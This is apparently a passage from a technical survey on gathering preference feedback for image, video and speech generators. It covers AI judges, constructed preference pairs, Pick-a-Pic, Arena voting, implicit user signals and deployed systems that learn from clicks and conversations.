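Automatic filtering can also make the remaining work harder. Suppose 200 of 10,000 clips are disturbing. An AI model handles the clear cases and sends annotators the 500 unclear ones, 150 of which are disturbing. The annotators see fewer disturbing clips in total, but the share of disturbing clips in their work rises from 2% to 30%, which a count of hours saved would not show.

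### Choosing which pairs people judge

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote is more informative when the two outputs are closely matched. The information it gives about the gap between their scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first output wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 when one output has a 90% chance of winning, so a vote on the even pair gives almost three times as much information. Active selection therefore asks people about the pairs whose results are hardest to predict with the reward model.

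Choosing closely matched pairs can save more votes when the outcomes of the other pairs are more predictable. Under WorldJen's ratings, the best generator should beat the worst about 82% of the time and the second-best about 56% of the time. A vote on the closer match gives only about 1.6 times as much information as a vote on the other, because even the worst generator often produced the better video. WorldJen gave annotators the pairs with the fewest votes first, which spreads the votes evenly but doesn't favour informative pairs.

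A reward model can also give each of two images a 50% chance of being preferred for two different reasons. It may be unable to count the fingers in them, or people may be evenly split, as when half prefer a blue poster and half a green one. People can quickly count the fingers, but more votes on the posters would only confirm the split. Training several reward models helps to tell these cases apart. A human label will probably improve the models if some strongly favour one image and others strongly favour the other, but it probably won't if they all predict an even split.

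Another option is to let an AI judge handle easy pairs and send only the hard ones to people. Islam and Song's results can be used to estimate how well this would work. They showed each pair to Gemini 3.7 Flash twice, swapping the positions of the answers. The model chose the right answer both times for 65.2% of pairs, chose the wrong answer both times for 13.2%, and gave inconsistent answers for the other 21.6%.

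Suppose a company accepts the AI judge's consistent verdicts and sends the other pairs to one person, who is right 93% of the time. Overall accuracy would be about 85%, compared with about 76% for the AI judge alone and 93% for people alone. The cost per pair would fall from $1.57 to about $0.41, including both AI verdicts. Almost all the remaining mistakes would be pairs on which the AI judge was consistently wrong, which people would never see. The contradictory cases may also be harder than average for people, which would lower both the accuracy and the saving.

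Having people judge a random sample of the accepted pairs would at least show how often the AI judge was wrong. A sample of 300 pairs would give the error rate to within about four percentage points.

### Using AI as judge or assistant

AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the 17 judges that Islam and Song tested, cost $21.44 for 630 pairs, or 3.4 cents each. A human rating cost 46 times as much. But Gemini was right on only 75.4% of pairs, and three models fine-tuned as judges did no better than chance.

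Much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. Each judge received only 128 frames from about 100 hours of video. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong, and in about 61 of them the search had missed the relevant part of the video. When three models were given frames from only the two correct segments, their accuracy improved, but by no more than about six points. The comparison with people also favours the people, because they had the relevant moments selected for them.

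Even on short clips, a model can lack a very basic ability, such as recognising when events are out of order. Li and colleagues cut videos into six pieces and put the pieces in the wrong order. Raters always preferred the original, but GPT-4.1 did so only 58.9% of the time, and giving it more frames made it less accurate. When a smaller model had generated one of the two videos, GPT-4.1 preferred the stronger model's video 85.5% of the time. Its preferences would therefore work fairly well as training labels for broad differences in quality, but poorly for the order of events.

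Having several people vote cancels out some of their mistakes, but asking an AI judge several times mostly repeats the same ones. Nine verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro were barely more accurate than one. AI judges are more reliable for rankings, and WorldJen's automatic judge put the six generators in the same order as people did. Inbasekar and colleagues rightly treat this as agreement only about the three tiers, since neither people nor the judge could reliably separate the generators within a tier.

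AI can also help people without replacing their judgement, as when Qwen-3.7-Plus selected the moments for Islam and Song's annotators. Judgements took 7 to 11 minutes, while watching two 30-minute segments would take an hour, which suggests a large saving of time. The study had no group that watched the full segments, so nobody knows how much the shortcut reduced accuracy. If the model misses the deciding moment, annotators may confidently agree on the wrong answer.

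The same Qwen model had already checked during the benchmark's construction that the answers were in the right order, so its assessment of which moments mattered influenced both the labels and the evidence that people used to check them. Having a few annotators watch the full segments would provide an independent check.

### Making pairs with a known order

Annotators don't have to decide which output is better if the developer has deliberately made one of them worse. For each question, Islam and Song's software wrote a correct answer and four versions with increasingly serious visual errors. Other AI models then rejected sets that were too easy to rank without the video or impossible to rank with it. The whole process cost $352 for 630 pairs, or about 56 cents each. Human labels cost $4.71 per pair, and that paid only for checking, not for writing the questions and answers. Human majorities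 overturned the intended order on only 5 of the 152 pairs they checked.

For some tasks, a program can check the result directly. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) has video generators solve puzzles, such as moving a dot through a maze to collect a key and then reach a door of the same colour. Its scoring program checks whether the dot moved, whether it reached the key and the right door, and whether it did so in the right order. Across nine models, the resulting rankings correlated above 0.9 with those based on human preferences. Once the rules exist, this scoring needs no annotators, but it works only for tasks with a checkable answer, and the puzzles look nothing like ordinary films.

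Li and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary generated videos and tested whether it could replace human training labels. They made worse versions in eight ways, for example by shuffling the pieces of a video, repeating frames to make the motion stutter, changing one detail in the prompt, or generating the video in 8 steps instead of 50. People checked 45 pairs of each type, and the team then made 160,000 training pairs without human labels.

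The team trained one reward model on these pairs alone. It has the same design and starting model as VideoReward, which was trained on a larger set of human-labelled pairs. The team also trained VideoReward further on the new pairs to produce a third model. The table shows how often each model agreed with human preferences on four benchmarks, excluding ties.

| Training labels | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 | MJ-Bench-Video |
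|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (VideoReward) | 73.2% | 69.9% | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| Constructed pairs only | 71.5% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Human, then constructed pairs | 73.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 69.0% |

The model without human labels was better on one benchmark and worse on three, although the gap on MJ-Bench-Video amounts to only about six of its 116 pairs. These results support adding constructed pairs to human labels more clearly than replacing human labels with them. The benchmarks are also imperfect. On each of the first three, Li and colleagues, knowing only which generators had made the two videos, could predict people's choices better than VideoReward did.

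A reward model trained on constructed pairs can also learn differences that people don't notice. Raters preferred the 50-step video to the 8-step one in 84% of the pairs they checked, but the trained reward models scored it higher at least 99% of the time. They had learnt to detect how the team made each pair, even when the difference didn't matter to viewers. Constructed pairs also can't show whether people prefer a slow, quiet film to a busy one, because neither is a damaged version of the other.

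The final test was to train a video generator with each reward model. Raters preferred the generator trained without human labels to the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 judgements. There were only 80 prompts, with three judgements for each, so the 95% interval is roughly 48% to 64% and includes an even split. The generator trained with the combined reward model had the highest overall VBench-2.0 score, 51.5 compared with 49.0 for VideoReward's. But its score on the part of the benchmark that tests the order of movements fell from 19.9 to 13.8 during this training, even though its reward model could pick out a shuffled video almost 90% of the time.

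## Can live feedback be collected on generated images, video and speech?

Unlike paid annotators, people who use an image generator write their own prompts and look at the results anyway, so an app can collect their choices between outputs while they work. Researchers gathered image preferences this way on a large scale in 2023, and public websites now do the same for video. Training on live reactions has progressed more slowly, especially for video and speech.

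### Pick-a-Pic and PickScore

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app that showed users two images for each prompt they wrote. Users picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. In pilots, engagement and agreement were better when users compared two images with ties allowed than when they compared four images, or two without ties.

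The team recruited users through social media, obtained their consent to publish the choices, and banned people who judged unreasonably fast. The app gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users on 66,798 prompts. The experiments used a filtered set of 583,747 training examples, about 16 per prompt.

Replacing only the rejected image saves computation, but it makes later choices more predictable. If a user judges consistently and all the images come from equally good settings, the image kept from the ninth comparison is the best of ten. The new image in the tenth comparison then has only a 1 in 11 chance of being chosen.

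PickScore, the reward model trained on these choices, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. It converts the prompt and the image into a list of numbers each and scores how well the two lists match. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a tie counting as half a win for each image. The table shows how often each scorer predicted users' choices on 500 test pairs. A scorer got half a point when only it or only the user called a tie. The last column shows how closely each scorer's ranking of 45 generator settings matched the users' ranking.

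| Scorer | Accuracy | Correlation with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.8% | – |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8% | – |
| CLIP-H, before fine-tuning | 60.8% | 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 0.49 |
| HPS | 66.7% | 0.67 |
| Human annotators | 68.0% | – |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 0.79 |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's accuracy "superhuman", but the human annotators were friends and colleagues who didn't know what the users had in mind. PickScore's 2.5-point lead over them amounts to only about 12 of the 500 pairs. Its lead over ImageReward and HPS, which appeared at about the same time, is larger, but PickScore was the only one of the three trained on data from the same app as the test. It also sometimes scored a prettier image above one that followed the prompt more faithfully.

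Researchers still use these choices years later. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a version with 851,293 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other generators of that period. Because the data includes an anonymous ID for each user, it can also support personal reward models. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits one for each of the 631 most active users and tests it on 50 of that user's other choices. Users gave the feedback live, but the training is offline and uses outputs from old models.

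### Public arenas for images and video

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, now collects votes on images and video as well as text. A user enters a prompt, compares outputs from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, as is done in reward modelling, but gives each generative model one score for all prompts instead of scoring each output.

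Rankings of this kind usually use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of d points means a winning chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Arena (2026) had collected 420,893 votes on 39 text-to-video models by 12 May 2026. ByteDance's leading model had 1,457 points and the runner-up had 1,435, so the leader should win about 53% of comparisons between the two. It should win about 66% of comparisons with the twelfth-ranked model, which had 1,339 points.

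Arena's *How It Works* says the site shares some of this feedback with developers to help them build better models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers who test unreleased models receive conversation data for the same purpose. Developers could therefore train on this data, but neither source shows that anyone has trained an image or video generator on it.

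Votes can also influence a model without entering its training data, because a developer may test several unreleased variants and release the one that scores highest. If ten variants are equally good and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, chance will make the highest score about 17 points too high on average. Arena therefore treats the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model gets enough votes after its release.

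Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, also lets the public vote on videos but doesn't count those votes in its rankings. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the rankings use only votes from screened evaluators. These evaluators compare ten-second clips made from a fixed set of prompts, and can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. About one in five comparisons is a check with a widely agreed answer, and the company discards all of a session's votes if the evaluator fails these checks. This should produce more reliable votes than an open website would, but the evaluators aren't judging videos they wanted for themselves.

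### What downloads, skips and interruptions mean

People also react to images, video and speech without voting. These reactions take no extra effort, but each could plausibly have a cause other than satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

| Behaviour | Tempting interpretation | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading an image or clip | The user likes it | The user wants raw material to repair in other software |
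| Generating another version | The first version was bad | The user liked it and wants to explore variations |
| Editing the result | The result was bad | The result was good enough to be worth improving |
| Skipping part of a video | It was boring | The user was looking for a particular moment |
| Replaying a video | It was enjoyable | The user was checking something that looked wrong |
| Interrupting a speaking assistant | The answer was bad | The user had already heard enough |

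Arena lets people download the clips for their own projects, so it could compare downloads with votes to see how often people download the clip they voted against.

Edits are probably the most informative of these signals, because they can show where the fault is. Someone who brushes over a hand and asks for a new one has marked the part that needs changing. But few people can redraw the hand themselves, the way a programmer can usually correct code, so the final image may be only the best version the generator could produce before the user gave up.

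Speech that overlaps with a voice assistant's answer is ambiguous. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) distinguishes a real interruption from a short sound of encouragement ("mm-hm"), a remark to somebody else in the room, and speech in the background. The assistant should stop only for a real interruption, but even a user who interrupts may be content with the answer. Suppose that 10% of spoken answers are bad, and users interrupt 40% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Only 4 of every 13 interruptions would be of a bad answer, so treating interruptions as negative feedback would mostly penalize good answers. What the user says next would be better evidence of whether the answer was bad.

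Research on images has made little use of implicit signals. *ImageGem* (2025) collected a large dataset of people's interactions with image generators, but used HPS scores to build its DPO pairs and left the implicit feedback for future work. Despite its title, *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trains on explicit feedback, the choices recorded in Pick-a-Pic.

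### How long one video comparison takes

Arena (2026) says on its video site that generation may take up to ten minutes and that clips usually last five to eight seconds. Users must view both clips before voting. The table is based on the assumptions that both clips last eight seconds, that they are generated at the same time, and that users take ten seconds to decide. The two-minute wait and all the figures for code are also assumptions.

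| Step | Video, two-minute wait | Video, ten-minute wait | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the output | 120 s | 600 s | 0.5 s |
| Watching or reading | 16 s | 16 s | 1 s |
| Deciding and responding | 10 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Total | 146 s | 626 s | 2.5 s |

With a two-minute wait, the video comparison takes about 58 times as long as accepting the line of code, but only 13 times as much attention (26 seconds against 2). Users can do something else while they wait, and Arena notifies them when the clips are ready, but some may never come back to vote. Those who do may be more patient or more invested in the result.

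The number of comparisons per person matters even more. In March 2026, Arena limited each user to two video generations in 24 hours, while programmers who use CodeBuddy trigger hundreds of completions a day. Detecting that people prefer one video model in 55% of comparisons rather than 50% takes about 800 votes and 1,600 clips. Viewing the clips and voting takes less than six hours in total, but at two votes per person per day, collecting the votes in one day takes 400 people. A video service therefore can't run anything like Cursor Tab's two-hour cycle unless it has very many users or relies on reactions to single clips.

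### When to show one output instead of two

A second output helps the user most when quality is uneven. If each clip has a 50% chance of being acceptable, showing two independently generated clips raises the chance that at least one is acceptable to 75%. If each has a 90% chance, a second clip raises it only to 99%, and the service still pays for twice as much generation. One clip is usually better when generation is slow and most results are good, unless the company badly needs comparisons.

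The case for a single output is clearer for speech, because a listener can't follow two spoken answers at once, and hearing them one after the other would interrupt the conversation. A single output also works well when many people see the same one. An online shop can show one advertising picture to half its visitors and another to the rest, then compare the click rates to learn which picture does better.

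Showing two outputs is more useful for a personal request that nobody else will repeat, because the same person can judge both. Regenerating an output produces a weaker pair, because users often ask for the second version only because the first disappointed them.

### Deployed systems that learn from users

The best-documented deployed image system makes images for online advertisements. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), many of them at the Chinese retailer JD.com, trained it on shoppers' clicks in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*. A language model describes a suitable background, and Stable Diffusion generates it around a photo of the product. The team collected a month of click data on 3.4 million images. They paired images of the same product that had different click rates, which gave 1.15 million training pairs for a reward model.

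Many of those labels must have been noisy, because an image needed only 50 views to enter the training data. Suppose two images have true click rates of 4% and 4.4%. With 50 views, each would get about two clicks, and the better one would get more clicks in only about 55% of the cases without a tie. The reward model predicted 58.6% of the test pairs correctly, while GPT-4o and other general models were close to chance. The test images had at least 1,000 views each, but at the same click rates about 30% of the labels would still be wrong, so noise probably explains part of the low accuracy.

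The language model then described two backgrounds for each product, the reward model chose between the resulting images, and DPO trained the language model on those choices. With ordinary DPO, the share of backgrounds that suited their product fell from 84% to 60%. For example, a sporty scene that attracts clicks for running shoes can end up behind a bottle of face cream. Chen and colleagues added a comparison much like mDPO's, which keeps the preferred background the same but changes the product information, by masking most of the photo or using another product's text. With this addition, the share fell only to 80%.

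In a week-long live test with over 10 million views, the full method raised the click rate by 7.4% over the untrained system, and ordinary DPO raised it by 5.7%. Advertising professionals removed mismatched images before shoppers saw them, so the test understates the harm that training on clicks without this review could do. The feedback took over a month to change the model, so this was batch training on live data rather than a fast loop. A platform can also use clicks without changing a generator. *Creative4U* (2025) picks among existing advertising images on the shopping site Taobao, and in a month-long test it increased clicks by 1.3% over an earlier selection method.

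For speech, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, trained on conversations between the public and Moshi, a voice assistant that can listen while it speaks. The team transcribed the conversations and discarded the users' audio, which protects their privacy but also removes any irritation in their voices. The conversations were live, but the preference labels came from a language model, which found problematic replies and wrote better ones. A speech synthesiser then turned both sides of the conversation back into audio. This produced more than 150,000 preference pairs about what Moshi said and when it spoke.

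Moshi produces one text token and eight audio tokens for every 80 milliseconds of its own speech. DPO training was unstable when it used the probabilities of all nine, so Wu and colleagues used only the text tokens. These include padding for moments when no new word begins, so the model could still learn about timing, but the loss could not directly correct its tone of voice. Training raised scores by an average of 3.1% on three question-answering tests and 6.9% on two safety tests. In short conversations, people also found the trained model more coherent, engaging and relevant.

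No company appears to have publicly described a deployed video generator that learns from its viewers' reactions. Some may be running one without disclosing it, since a company with both a video app and a generator would have plenty of skips and replays to train on.

### Laboratory studies with people

A person can retrain an image generator in one sitting if the task is narrow enough. In *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an evaluator marks each image in a batch as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network learns to place good images near the best one and bad images further away, and each image's reward is its closeness to the best one. The method then uses these rewards to update Stable Diffusion and starts the next batch from random noise similar to the noise that produced the good images.

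Three evaluators each gave 512 labels per prompt, in eight batches of 64. The table shows the share of images that met the prompt's requirements. DreamBooth is an older method that fine-tunes the generator on a few example images, and here it used the four best.

| Prompt | Original model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 81% |
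| A black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 75% |
| Narcissus flowers reflected in a spring | 41% | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | >99% |

HERO did best on every prompt, but for the mountains a better prompt did almost as well without any labels. The evaluators also judged the results of training on their own feedback, which may have favoured HERO. On the harder task of drawing a normal hand, HERO raised the success rate from 12% to 34% with 1,152 labels. An earlier method, D3PO, needed about 5,000 labels to reach 33%.

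The same procedure would be much slower for video. Watching 512 eight-second clips and spending two seconds on each label would take about 85 minutes. Generating the clips one at a time, at two minutes each, would take another 17 hours, so a live session would need many machines working in parallel.

Leaving the model's weights unchanged is faster still. *FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) feeds the images a user has reacted to back into the generator's attention layers, which influences the next images immediately. This suits personal taste, but it doesn't improve the model for other users.

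### Simulated users and automatic judges

Much of the recent work on speech replaces the listener with software. *CharDuplex* (2026) trains a voice model to stay in character, using one language model both to play the user and to compute the reward. Each update uses 32 simulated conversations of up to 41.6 seconds, or up to about 22 minutes of talk, which would be tedious for a person to supply repeatedly. Kyutai's *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models* uses GRPO to train Moshi to handle pauses, turn-taking and interruptions, with a separate designed reward for each skill. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) generates several replies to each user turn, scores them automatically and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

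These methods can compare several replies at the same point in a conversation, which is impossible with a live listener. They can also teach a model to stop when somebody interrupts. But in CharDuplex's training dialogues, software proposes where interruptions could occur and a language model chooses among those places, so the data can't show why real listeners interrupt.
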